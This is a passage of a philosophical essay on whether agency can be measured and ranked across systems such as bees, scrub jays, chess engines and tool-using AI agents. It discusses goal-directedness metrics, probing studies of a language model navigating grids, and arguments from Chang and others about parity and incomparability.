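MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it has a certain goal. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, works as follows:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. For the mouse, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
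2. For every level of success the system could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Using the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. Covering every level of success means that a clumsy system can still count as pursuing the goal.
3. Pick whichever of these models best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Compare its predictions with blind guessing, which gives every option the same probability.

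The score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability, added up over all the decisions:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *p*(*d*) − log 1/*n* ) ]

Here *p*(*d*) is the probability the model gives to the decision *d* the system makes in its situation, and *n* is the number of options the system had. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and "max" means we use the best model from step 3. The score is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

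Suppose a system chooses the better of two options 90% of the time. The best model also gives the better option a probability of 0.9, so the score is:

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ ½ ≈ −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits

A system that always chooses the better of two options is perfectly predictable, so the first part of the sum is 0 and the score is 1 bit. If a system always chooses the best of eight options, a random guess would be right one time in eight, so the score is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

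| How the system chooses | Score in bits | Share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0% |
| Better of two, 90% of the time | 0.53 | 53% |
| Better of two, always | 1 | 100% |
| Best of eight, 65% of the time | 1.08 | 36% |
| Best of eight, always | 3 | 100% |

The fourth row assumes that the other seven options are equally bad and that the system's mistakes are spread evenly among them. This system chooses wrongly about a third of the time, yet it scores higher than one that always chooses correctly between only two options. That is reasonable for a measure of evidence, because it is harder to find the best of eight options by luck. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is goal-directed rather than random, and note that larger problems leave more room for such evidence.

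As a measure of agency, the score is harder to defend. One could argue that more options give a system more agency, and the number of options is one of the eight dimensions in the list mentioned earlier. On that view, the formula combines two dimensions, options and reliability, at a fixed rate of exchange. Dividing each score by its maximum, as in the last column, would change the rate and put the system with two options far ahead. The formula therefore contains an aggregation rule, even though it produces only one number.

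The number of options can also depend on how we describe them. A bee that always flies in the single best direction scores 3 bits if we distinguish eight directions and about 8.5 if we distinguish 360. A person with locked-in syndrome who answers yes-or-no questions with their eyes can score at most 1 bit per answer, however carefully they think. Scores add up over decisions, so ten perfect choices between two options score 10 bits, and the person could overtake the bee just by answering more questions.

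### Which goal, and measured by what?

When we don't know which goal to test, MacDermott and colleagues suggest trying many utility functions and keeping the highest score. They tested the measure with a known goal and with an unknown one in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where a system has to reach a goal while the wind pushes it toward a cliff. As they made the system's behaviour more random, both scores fell toward zero.

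They then enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four and gave the system the best possible behaviour each time. Its score for the true goal fell, because success in an easier task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when they searched for the goal that fitted best, because the system headed for the nearest goal squares, which fitted a goal of reaching only those. The same behaviour can look more or less goal-directed depending on which goal we test.

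Trying every goal does not solve the problem either. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation scores the maximum for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative. Somebody therefore has to choose which features of the world the goals may concern, and if the system is pursuing something nobody thought to include, its score will be misleadingly low. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if one early difference takes them into different surroundings.

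Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such problems rule out any objective measurement of goal-directedness. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. The mouse would behave differently under each goal in situations that the experiment did not include, and we can always describe a goal more finely. Measurement is even harder when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may be bad at following a scent. A model that leaves out its competitor would treat a bluff as a mistake. A model that includes both mice has to represent what each expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

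Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. But they don't consider such measures misguided, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. Researchers could therefore still use a score to compare two mice in the same maze, where the assumptions are equally reasonable for both.

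Even a perfect measure of goal-directedness would measure agency only if agency is just goal-directedness, as the monist believes. MacDermott and colleagues call goal-directedness a key aspect of agency. Their score would not show whether a system initiates its own actions, learned its skills or can reflect on its reasons.

### Looking inside a language model

A system may score low on behaviour because it is not really pursuing the goal or because it is pursuing it badly. To tell these apart, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both what a model did and what happened inside it. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, to navigate to a goal square on grids it could see in full. The grids had five sizes and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination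 and ten attempts at each grid.

The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games.

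In a third test, the grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model's moves were optimal slightly more often with the key there than without it (76.0% against 74.3%), but it reached the goal less often (71.4% against 75.5%). These differences are small, but two sensible measures of how well the model pursued its goal ranked the two conditions in opposite orders.

Arghal and colleagues trained small separate networks, called probes, to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes got about 70% to 75% of the squares right and, on average, placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from errors in the model's internal map. But some of these matches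 could be luck, since on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal.

The model's activity also contained information about its plans. A probe could predict the model's next move 66% of the time after it had reasoned in writing, compared with 42% before and 25% for guessing. The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the overall layout to the next step.

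This evidence has limits. The prompt contained the goal's location, so finding it in the model's activity shows that the model keeps track of the goal square, not that it wants to get there. Altering the activity in a single layer did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear how much the model uses the information the probes read. Rajcic and Søgaard had less success with a harder problem. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and their probes did no better than chance at identifying from a network's weights which task it had learned.

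Arghal and colleagues do not combine their results into a score, and doing so would be hard. One model might have an accurate map but be easily distracted from its goal by keys. Another might not be distracted by keys but have a poor map, and so less accurate information about where the goal is. The two might make the same number of mistakes, so a score that only counted mistakes would not distinguish them.

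### A hierarchy of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also consider behaviour a poor guide. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. They propose looking instead at how a system transforms the information that it receives, and sort systems into three classes:

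- Class I systems react to their current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory, so their response also depends on past inputs, but they always follow the same rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier activity.

A Class II system follows *R* = *T*(*I*), where *I* is the input, *R* is the response and *T* is a fixed rule, apart from random noise. A Class III system needs a second equation, *T*<sub>next</sub> = *G*(*T*, *R*), where *G* describes how each response changes the rule. Kagan and colleagues propose that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for agency.

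They simulated a simple thermostat as an example of Class I and a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage previously applied to it, as an example of Class II. Their Class III example was a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity, as some receptors in living cells do. They fed each a signal that rose and fell regularly and plotted its output against its input. The thermostat's output followed fixed lines, which indicates no memory. The ordinary memristor kept tracing the same loop, which indicates memory without adaptation. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted. In further tests, its delay in responding also grew over time, while the thermostat had no delay and the ordinary memristor had a constant one.

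The classes are easier to test for than most of Dung's dimensions, but they do not rank systems by agency. An older chess engine that never learns from its games follows a fixed rule, so it would be in a lower class than the adaptive memristor, a single electrical component. Hardly anyone would say that the memristor has more agency than the engine. Kagan and colleagues could agree, since they don't claim that everything in Class III has agency, but they would have to deny that the engine has any. The classes also don't distinguish between two systems in Class III, such as a bee and a human.

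It can also be unclear which class a system belongs to. The adaptive memristor adjusts its sensitivity according to equations that never change, so if we count its sensitivity as part of its memory instead of its rule, it has a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II. The thermostat in their simulation switches on a timetable that does not depend on its input, whereas a real one switches because the room gets too cold.

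### Why agency may depend on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They use four conditions for agency, taken mainly from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. A system must have a boundary separating it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition first requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. Together, these choices form a reference frame.

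The first choice is where to draw the system's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that we can treat a stick as part of the person using it or as part of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. With a program that learns, the system could include the whole neural network or only its last few layers. Moving the boundary can change important quantities, as well as which behaviour counts as best.

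Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model. A bird seems to flap its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But Abel and colleagues cite work on causal models in which one reasonable choice of variables reveals an agent and another does not.

The third condition, having a goal, is too easy to meet on its own. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is also consistent with a goal that values every outcome equally. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's requirement that ascribing the goal be useful.

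Finally, we have to decide which changes count as adaptation. A program that gives a different fixed response to each input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if it has to change how it responds to the same input.

A thermostat illustrates all four choices. We can draw the boundary around the control unit alone or include the heater. We can treat the thermostat as the source of the heating or trace the heating back to the person who set the dial. If it breaks and always sets the room to 20°C, we can say it has lost its goal or that its goal is now 20°C. We can count switching the heater on as adapting, or say the thermostat adapts only if it changes its rule. With the more generous choices, it meets all four conditions and is an agent. With the stricter ones, it is not an agent, because failing any one condition is enough to rule it out.

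Abel and colleagues' examples don't establish their claim that these choices are arbitrary. Several boundaries may be reasonable without every boundary being equally good. The claim that a rock "wants to convince everyone that it is a rock" predicts nothing about the rock that physics does not. A dog may well have more agency than a bacterium in every frame that anyone would seriously use.

Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence would make agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But speed also depends on a frame of reference, and there are still objective facts about it. Suppose two cars are travelling in the same direction along a road, one at 60 km/h and the other at 40. Relative to the road, the first is faster. Relative to a bus going the same way at 60, the first is standing still and the second is moving backward at 20, so the second is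 faster. The question of which car is faster is incomplete until we say relative to what, but once we do, the answer is not a matter of opinion.

### Can one frame serve both systems?

Drivers rarely mention the frame when they state a speed because they all measure it relative to the road. If there were an equally natural frame for agency, we could measure every system in it and rank them all. A shared frame is realistic for systems that face the same choices. Two mice in one maze have the same options and the same cheese, and researchers can give two language models the same grids. Fixing the frame and the formula then gives a complete ranking, but it ranks agency only to the extent that the formula measures agency.

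Finding one frame for the bee and the chess engine is much harder. Using the same goal for both won't work, because the measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives a system zero for any goal it can't affect. The engine would get zero for collecting nectar, and so would the bee for winning at chess. We could instead use the same rule to choose a frame for each system, such as taking whichever goal best predicts it. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could be the basis for such a rule, but they leave open how to choose among the possible rules.

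A shared rule still doesn't make the resulting numbers comparable. Suppose the bee chooses the better of two flowers 90% of the time and the engine finds the best of eight moves 65% of the time. As in the table above, the engine scores higher in bits (1.08 to 0.53), but the bee scores higher as a share of each system's maximum (53% to 36%). Both methods apply the same rule to both systems. To choose between the methods, we would still have to decide whether having more actions to choose from should count toward agency.

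The boundary matters just as much for the chatbot and the tool-using agent, which may contain the same model. If we draw the boundary around the model, they are one system and there is nothing to compare. If we include the surrounding program, they are two systems, and the agent has many more ways to act. Similarly, a person with locked-in syndrome has more options if we count their eye-controlled computer as part of them.

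A cautious response is to rank one system above another only when it scores higher in every reasonable frame, much as Sen ranks living standards only when all acceptable weightings agree. The dog would still rank above the bacterium, but the bee and the engine would probably remain unranked, even though a single number was supposed to make every pair comparable.

### Does agency belong to single systems at all?

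Some social scientists reject any attempt to measure a system's agency. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency emerges from social interactions in which people treat someone or something as answerable for what happens, and is not a property that an individual has more or less of. They quote the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI systems are becoming more agentic. Such talk may also help companies, since people who regard a program as an agent may blame it instead of its makers.

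Timaite and Castelle base their account on work by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and that they recognise rights and duties connected with it. Both can be spread over several people and machines. The driver of an ordinary car controls it and usually has to answer for an accident. In a self-driving car, the person behind the wheel, the car and the manufacturer all affect what happens, and people dispute which of them should answer for it.

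The authors examined six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and the ability to design behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any element of accountability. They also asked whether people would blame an AI agent for a failure, expect it to explain itself, or give it a present and expect something in return. In 2025, they thought at least some of these ideas still sounded absurd.

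This account explains how two identical programs can differ in what people allow them to do and in who answers for the results. The formulas leave this difference out, and studying the programs alone would not reveal it. The account is also a good fit for the tool-using agent, whose abilities come partly from the tools, permissions and instructions that people give it.

Agency more plausibly exists at several levels at once than only in whole arrangements. A company can act, and so can an employee who decides to ignore its instructions. A tool-using agent works with the person who instructs it, both may work for a company, and the company depends on suppliers and laws. If only the largest arrangement had agency, we could not say that the person had done anything.

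We can also compare the parts of an arrangement. If engineers replace one model with another and keep the tools, permissions and users the same, any difference in what the arrangement can achieve is due to the models. This comparison is meaningful within that arrangement, but it doesn't measure how much agency either model has outside it. Even if agency belonged only to arrangements, people could still ask whether one arrangement has more of it than another.

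The claim that agency requires accountability is also less convincing for bacteria and animals than for people and their machines. Bacteria swam toward food long before anyone existed who could hold them to account. Someone who thinks accountability matters could add it as a dimension that depends on how others treat a system. The bacterium, the bee and the scrub jay would then tie at the bottom of that dimension, since nobody expects them to answer for what they do.

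## Pairs in which neither system seems to have more agency

On the illustrative levels for Dung's dimensions, the scrub jay is higher than the tool-using agent on autonomy and efficacy, the agent is higher on planning, and they tie on goal-directedness and intentionality. Neither dominates the other, but some further rule might still rank them. There are two arguments that no such rule could be right, because neither system has more agency and they are not equal either. Philosophers first developed both arguments for other comparisons.

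### The trade-off argument

One argument starts from the conflict between dimensions:

1. The jay is higher than the agent on some dimensions of agency and lower on another.
2. If either has at least as much agency as the other, some correct way of weighing the dimensions must give that result.
3. Reasonable ways of weighing them give different results, and nothing makes any one of them correct.
4. So neither system has at least as much agency as the other.

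"At least as much" covers both having more and being equal, so the conclusion is that the jay and the agent are incomparable.

The economist John Maynard Keynes reasoned this way about probability in 1921. Suppose three sets of experiments each support a generalisation. One set contains more experiments, another varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a wider generalisation. Keynes wrote that there is surely "no answer" to the question of which generalisation the evidence makes most probable.

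*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) finds the same reasoning in several later writers but rejects its conclusion. In Hans Kamp's 1975 example, Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. People treat both abilities as signs of cleverness but have no rule for weighing one against the other. Sen made a similar point about inequality, which also has many aspects. If one country has a few extremely rich people and another has a large group far below everyone else, it may be impossible to say which is more unequal.

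These writers make different claims. Keynes denied that the probabilities were equal or unequal. Kamp wrote that neither person is cleverer "before any decision has been made", which suggests that people could decide how to weigh the two abilities. That fits a vague comparison better than an incomparable pair. Sen wrote only that we may be unable to decide, which would also be true if there were an answer that nobody knew.

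For agency, the doubtful step is the claim that nothing makes one weighting correct. If we treated the illustrative levels as amounts, the jay would lead by two on autonomy and one on efficacy, and the agent by one on planning. The agent would then come out ahead only if the weight of planning were greater than the weight of efficacy plus twice the weight of autonomy. This doesn't show that the jay has more agency, because the levels show only order, and the gap between the jay's planning and the agent's could be far larger than one step suggests. Choosing weights to suit a particular purpose would only answer a narrower question than which system has more agency.

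The argument is less convincing as a case against equality. Someone who finds no reason to rank either system higher might conclude that they have equal agency, just as a judge who can't decide which of two divers was better gives them the same score. The next argument is meant to rule this out.

### The small-improvement argument

Ronald de Sousa introduced the small-improvement argument for preferences in 1974, and Joseph Raz later applied it to judgements of value. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) illustrates it with a career in corporate law and one in philosophy, described so that neither seems better. An extra $1,000 makes the legal career slightly better than it was, but apparently not better than the philosophical one. If the two had been equally good, the extra $1,000 would have made the legal career the better one.

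The same argument can be made about agency:

1. Neither the jay nor the tool-using agent has more agency than the other.
2. A second jay, which plans slightly further ahead and is otherwise the same, has more agency than the first.
3. The second jay does not have more agency than the tool-using agent.
4. So the first jay and the tool-using agent do not have equal agency.

To prove that the conclusion follows, let *J* be the first jay, *J*⁺ the better planner and *M* the tool-using agent, and write *x* ≥ *y* for "*x* has at least as much agency as *y*". The proof assumes that ≥ is transitive (if *x* ≥ *y* and *y* ≥ *z*, then *x* ≥ *z*) and that *x* has more agency than *y* exactly when *x* ≥ *y* but not *y* ≥ *x*.

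Suppose *J* and *M* were equal, so that *J* ≥ *M* and *M* ≥ *J*. The better planner has more agency than the first jay, so *J*⁺ ≥ *J*, and by transitivity *J*⁺ ≥ *M*. But *J*⁺ does not have more agency than *M*, so *M* ≥ *J*⁺ as well. Then *J* ≥ *M* ≥ *J*⁺, so *J* ≥ *J*⁺, which contradicts the premise that *J*⁺ has more agency than *J*. The first jay and the agent are therefore not equal, and since neither has more agency, they are incomparable.

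Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise or transitivity. The safest premise seems to be that the jay that plans better has more agency than the other, because the two are otherwise the same. Chang warns that an improvement in one respect can sometimes make something worse overall, as when too much pleasure unbalances a life. A jay that neglected today's food to plan for next winter might be an example, but it would pursue some of its goals less well, so the two jays would differ in more than planning. A monist who thinks that agency is only goal-directedness would still reject the premise, because on that view better planning adds skill but not agency.

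A subtler objection is that "equal" often means only "roughly equal". Dorr and colleagues imagine the chair of a hiring committee saying that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to object that teaching one more class would then have given one of them the better CV. By such a rough standard, the two jays would count as equal too. If we count a few minutes of extra planning, we are using a finer standard, and it is no longer so obvious that neither the first jay nor the agent has more agency. Dorr and colleagues suggest that the premises may never all be true by the same standard.

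Supporters can answer by applying the fine standard throughout. They then need a reason to believe that neither the jay nor the agent has even slightly more agency, and the obvious reason is that no weighting of the dimensions is correct. The small-improvement argument therefore depends partly on the trade-off argument, but it adds a separate reason to think the two systems aren't tied.

### Do we know that neither has more, or can we just not tell?

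The jay and the agent might seem incomparable only because comparing them is difficult. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) tests three versions of the small-improvement argument against this objection. Raz's version starts from attitudes, such as those of someone who is indifferent between a coffee and a tea and remains indifferent when the tea becomes slightly more fragrant. But Donald Regan pointed out that a person may be indifferent because they are unsure which is better. A second version starts from considered judgements, such as that neither of two careers is better. These can also be mistaken, particularly when the careers are very different.

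Chang's later paper gives two examples in which ignorance seems less likely. In one, you taste a coffee and a tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. You are the authority on how things taste to you, so it is hard to see what you could be missing. In the other, a committee reads all the work of two candidates, discusses it at length, and concludes that neither has more philosophical talent. Chang argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion and doesn't merely lack evidence that one candidate is ahead. Anyone who thinks such judgements are regularly wrong should explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

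Neither example transfers easily to agency. Nobody can judge a jay's agency with a taster's authority. Experts on the jay and the agent are also in a weaker position than the committee, because researchers still dispute how well the two plan. If the agent turned out to plan only as well as the jay, the jay would have more agency.

Chang's abstract version avoids judgements about a particular pair. For agency, we can imagine a long series of possible jays in which each differs from the next by one small change on one dimension:

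- At the bottom is a jay with ordinary planning but only as much autonomy and efficacy as the tool-using agent. The agent dominates it.
- Small gains in autonomy and efficacy lead up to an ordinary jay.
- Small gains in planning then lead to a jay that plans as far ahead as the agent. This jay dominates the agent.

We don't need weights to tell that the jay at one end of the series has less agency than the agent and the jay at the other end has more. If one system also had more agency in every comparison in between, a single small change somewhere in the series would have to take a jay from having less agency than the agent to having more. It is hard to believe that planning one minute further ahead could do this. If neither that nor any other small change can, at least one jay in the series has neither more nor less agency than the agent.

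That jay can't have exactly as much agency as the agent either. If it did, half a step up would give it more than the agent and half a step down would give it less, so one full step would again take it from less to more.

This version works even if we don't know where the actual jay belongs in the series. But it assumes that every dimension allows very small changes. If autonomy had only three or four levels, one step could easily be large enough to change the ranking. The argument also assumes that no small change can take a jay from behind to ahead. This resembles the assumption that one hair can't make the difference between being bald and not, so some philosophers think that such comparisons are vague. Chang replies that repeating the assumption about hairs leads to the absurd conclusion that nobody is bald, whereas hers allows many small changes together to put the jay ahead.

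### What could be true of such a pair

Suppose the arguments succeed, so that neither the jay nor the agent has more agency and they are not equal. Chang distinguishes two possibilities. Some comparative relation might still hold between them, which Chang calls being "on a par", or none might hold. Chang uses "incomparable" only for the second case. In a broader sense the word also covers parity, so we can call the second case strict incomparability.

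A comparison can also fail because agency does not apply to one of the systems, just as tastiness does not apply to the number four. Chang calls this noncomparability and distinguishes it from merely lacking a quality. A lamp isn't tasty, but it is the sort of thing that could be, so we can say that a cake is tastier than a lamp. If tool-using agents simply lacked agency, they would be like the lamp, and the jay would have more agency than any of them. The comparison would fail only if software were the wrong sort of thing to have agency, as it might seem to someone who thinks only living organisms could have it.

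Agency can be a proper basis for comparison even though it has five dimensions. Chang allows that the respect in which we compare two things may be just a list of relevant considerations. "Goodness as a career", for instance, might just combine salary, interest, colleagues and free time, and we can still say that some careers are better than others. So only someone with a restrictive view of what can have agency could plausibly call the jay and the agent noncomparable.

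Parity is harder to grasp because everyday language has no established word for it. Chang compares people who overlook it to someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person would notice that neither tastes better and conclude that the bowls can't be compared, because they have overlooked equality. Chang thinks most philosophers have overlooked parity, a fourth relation, in the same way.

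Chang's thesis describes parity in terms of differences. If one item is better than another, the difference favours the better one. If they are equal, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither, much as London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart whichever city we start from. On this account, the jay and the agent would differ greatly in agency, but neither would have more.

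*Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that no representation of value by intervals is compatible with parity. If so, parity would have to be more than imprecise scoring, and we could not explain it by giving each item a range of scores and counting items as on a par when their ranges overlap.

### Chang's argument for parity

Chang supports parity with what she calls the chaining argument. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, that runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative. Chang relies on the principle that if two very different items are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't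 make them incomparable. Applied at each step back up the series, this principle implies that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo. Since neither of the two is more creative and they are not equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

The same argument applies to agency, using the series of jays. The agent dominates the jay at the bottom, so those two are comparable. If no small change can make a comparable pair incomparable, the agent is also comparable with the ordinary jay. If neither the agent nor the ordinary jay has more agency and they are not equal, they must be on a par.

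Chang limits the principle to cases in which we can balance the relevant respects against one another. It fails under the Pareto principle, which has the same structure as dominance. Suppose two people's levels of well-being are (10, 9) in one situation and (9, 10) in another. Neither is better under the Pareto principle. Raising the 9 in the second situation to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a small change makes an incomparable pair comparable.

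This limit matters for agency. If one system must dominate another to have more agency, the agent stops having more as soon as a jay in the series is even slightly more autonomous. That small change violates the principle, so the argument for parity fails. But anyone who ranks a person who needs help opening jars above a bacterium accepts that a large lead in planning can outweigh a small shortfall in efficacy, which is a kind of balancing. Still, we may be able to balance the dimensions only in such lopsided cases.

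### The objection that parity rests on a blurred boundary

The main objection, from Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014), is that the chaining argument resembles a well-known fallacy. The fallacy starts from the premises that someone with £1 is not rich and that one more pound can't make someone rich if they weren't already. Repeating this step 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that someone with £1 million is not rich. The step seems plausible because "rich" has no exact boundary.

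According to Elson, "comparable with Mozart" may have a blurred boundary too. Sculptors near Talentlessi would be comparable with Mozart and sculptors near Michelangelo would be strictly incomparable with him, with no exact point where one group ended and the other began. Chang's principle would then seem true at every step, just as the principle about pounds does, even without a fourth relation. If the boundary is exact instead, relying on the principle, which rules out such a boundary, assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Either way, the chaining argument gives someone who believes in strict incomparability no new reason to give it up.

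Chang anticipated part of this objection. She notes that things can be more or less bald but apparently not more or less comparable, which suggests that "comparable" is not vague, though she grants that this may not be decisive. She also argues that hard cases are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". Elson replies that this does not address the boundary of strict incomparability. Michelangelo could be a clear case of strict incomparability with Mozart even if some lesser sculptors were borderline cases.

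Such a boundary could arise for agency under Sen's method, which ranks one system above another only when every acceptable weighting agrees. As the jays in the series improve, at least one weighting eventually stops favouring the agent. If it is unclear exactly which weightings are acceptable, it is also unclear where this happens. The step from comparable to incomparable would then be real but impossible to locate, as Elson's objection requires.

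Elson does not claim to have shown that parity is false, or even that the chaining argument is definitely a fallacy. Boot goes further: he rejects Chang's principle and agrees with Raz that small-improvement cases support incomparability.

To choose between parity and strict incomparability for agency, one could ask whether an overall difference in agency can be large or small even when neither system has more. Two crows might each be slightly better than the other at something, while the jay and the agent differ in almost everything about how they act. If the jay and the agent are on a par, it should make sense to say that they are further apart in agency than the crows are. If they are strictly incomparable, they differ on each dimension but have no overall difference that could be large or small. Ordinary talk about agency does not seem to settle which view is right, and an experiment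 on jays couldn't settle it either.

Parity also may not apply to agency at all. Chang proposes it for comparisons of value, such as which career is better, and contrasts these with comparisons of length. Parity matters partly because Chang holds that we can justify choosing one option over another only if the two are comparable, but most comparisons of agency describe systems without recommending one over another. The examples of cleverness and probability show that the trade-off argument applies beyond questions of what is good, but extending Chang's case for a fourth relation to agency would take a separate argument. Without that argument, strict incomparability explains the same facts with one fewer relation.

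### The same dispute about consciousness

Researchers similarly disagree over whether one creature can be more conscious than another. In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen criticised the medical scale that runs from coma to full wakefulness. They object that being conscious means having a subjective point of view, which does not seem to come in degrees. A sighted person may be conscious of more things than a blind person, but is not therefore more conscious. They also argue that a single scale can't represent states of consciousness because these differ in several respects, including which contents can enter consciousness and how far a person can use those contents to reason and act.

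Andrew Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023) argues that the most prominent objections to degrees of consciousness fail. Lee examines what "more conscious than" means and what would make a property that comes in degrees count as degrees of consciousness. Lee concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, but that most theories imply that it does.

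Agency can come in degrees even if the boundary between having it and lacking it is all-or-nothing, just as one bent wire can be more bent than another although every wire is either straight or bent. It can also have several dimensions and still come in degrees, as health does. But degrees don't guarantee that every pair can be ranked. Even if Lee is right that some creatures are more conscious than others, there could still be pairs of conscious creatures, or of agents, in which neither has more consciousness or agency than the other and the two are not equal.

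The objection about points of view is harder to apply to agency than to consciousness. Dung defines agency without reference to consciousness, and that definition gives no reason to think agency is indivisible. The nearest parallel is the monist's claim that planning and efficacy let a system do more without making it more of an agent. That claim needs its own defence, because our concept of agency is more closely tied to how much a system can do than our concept of consciousness is to how much a system is conscious of.

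More may also be hidden from us about consciousness than about agency. Nobody can observe an octopus's experience directly, and a successful theory might reveal that consciousness depends on a single quantity, such as the one integrated information theory proposes. We can therefore reasonably suspect that two creatures seem incomparable in consciousness only because we don't know enough. Researchers can study most of Dung's dimensions of agency more directly. If they knew everything about how the jay and the agent behave and select their actions and still could not say which had more agency, it would be much less clear what further fact they could be missing.

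## The argument that any two agents can be ranked

If the trade-off and small-improvement arguments are right, two systems can both have agency without one having more than the other or both having the same amount. Dorr and colleagues deny that such a pair is possible. They defend comparability for every comparative expression in ordinary language, including "good", "clever" and "healthy". If their thesis also covers "agentic", a scrub jay has more agency than a tool-using agent, less, or exactly as much.

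Linguists who study comparatives mostly assume comparability, while many philosophers, especially ethicists, reject it. Dorr and colleagues argue that the linguists' assumption is correct.

### What the principle says

For any adjective *F*, the principle is:

If two things are each at least as *F* as themselves, then at least one of them is at least as *F* as the other.

The condition excludes things to which the word does not apply, so it is not empty. A song, for example, is not as hairy as anything, including itself, so the argument does not require ranking two songs by hairiness. The jay and the tool-using agent both meet the condition for agency, unless only living things can have agency.

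The word must also keep the same meaning throughout. A seminar and Fifth Avenue can both be long, but neither is at least as long as the other, because one is long in time and the other in space. Chai and Railton point out that definitions of "agency" vary with people's purposes. If one person means acting for reasons and another means acting without help, comparability implies a complete ranking for each meaning, but not a single ranking that covers both. Someone who thinks "agency" is only a label for five separate capacities can therefore accept comparability, but it is a problem for someone who thinks agency is one thing with five dimensions and that some pairs of agents are incomparable in it.

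### What people infer from "not as good as"

If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better, even though papers can be good in many ways. But if the two papers could be incomparable, this inference would be invalid, because Taylor's could fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. Most people would likewise infer from "The bee isn't as agentic as the engine" that the engine is more agentic.

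Dorr and colleagues describe two similar inferences. If Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's, then Kyle's is at least as good. If Taylor's paper is no less interesting than Kyle's, then it is at least as interesting. Both inferences would fail if the papers were incomparable, and comparability explains why all three inferences seem valid.

Not every relation supports such inferences. If my carburettor is not part of your computer, it doesn't follow that your computer is part of my carburettor. But the inferences with "as" and "more" seem valid even when the adjective is made up. If Ann isn't as "glof" as Ben, Ben must be glofer than Ann, whatever "glof" means. This suggests that the pattern comes from the grammar of comparison, so it should also hold for a fairly new word like "agentic".

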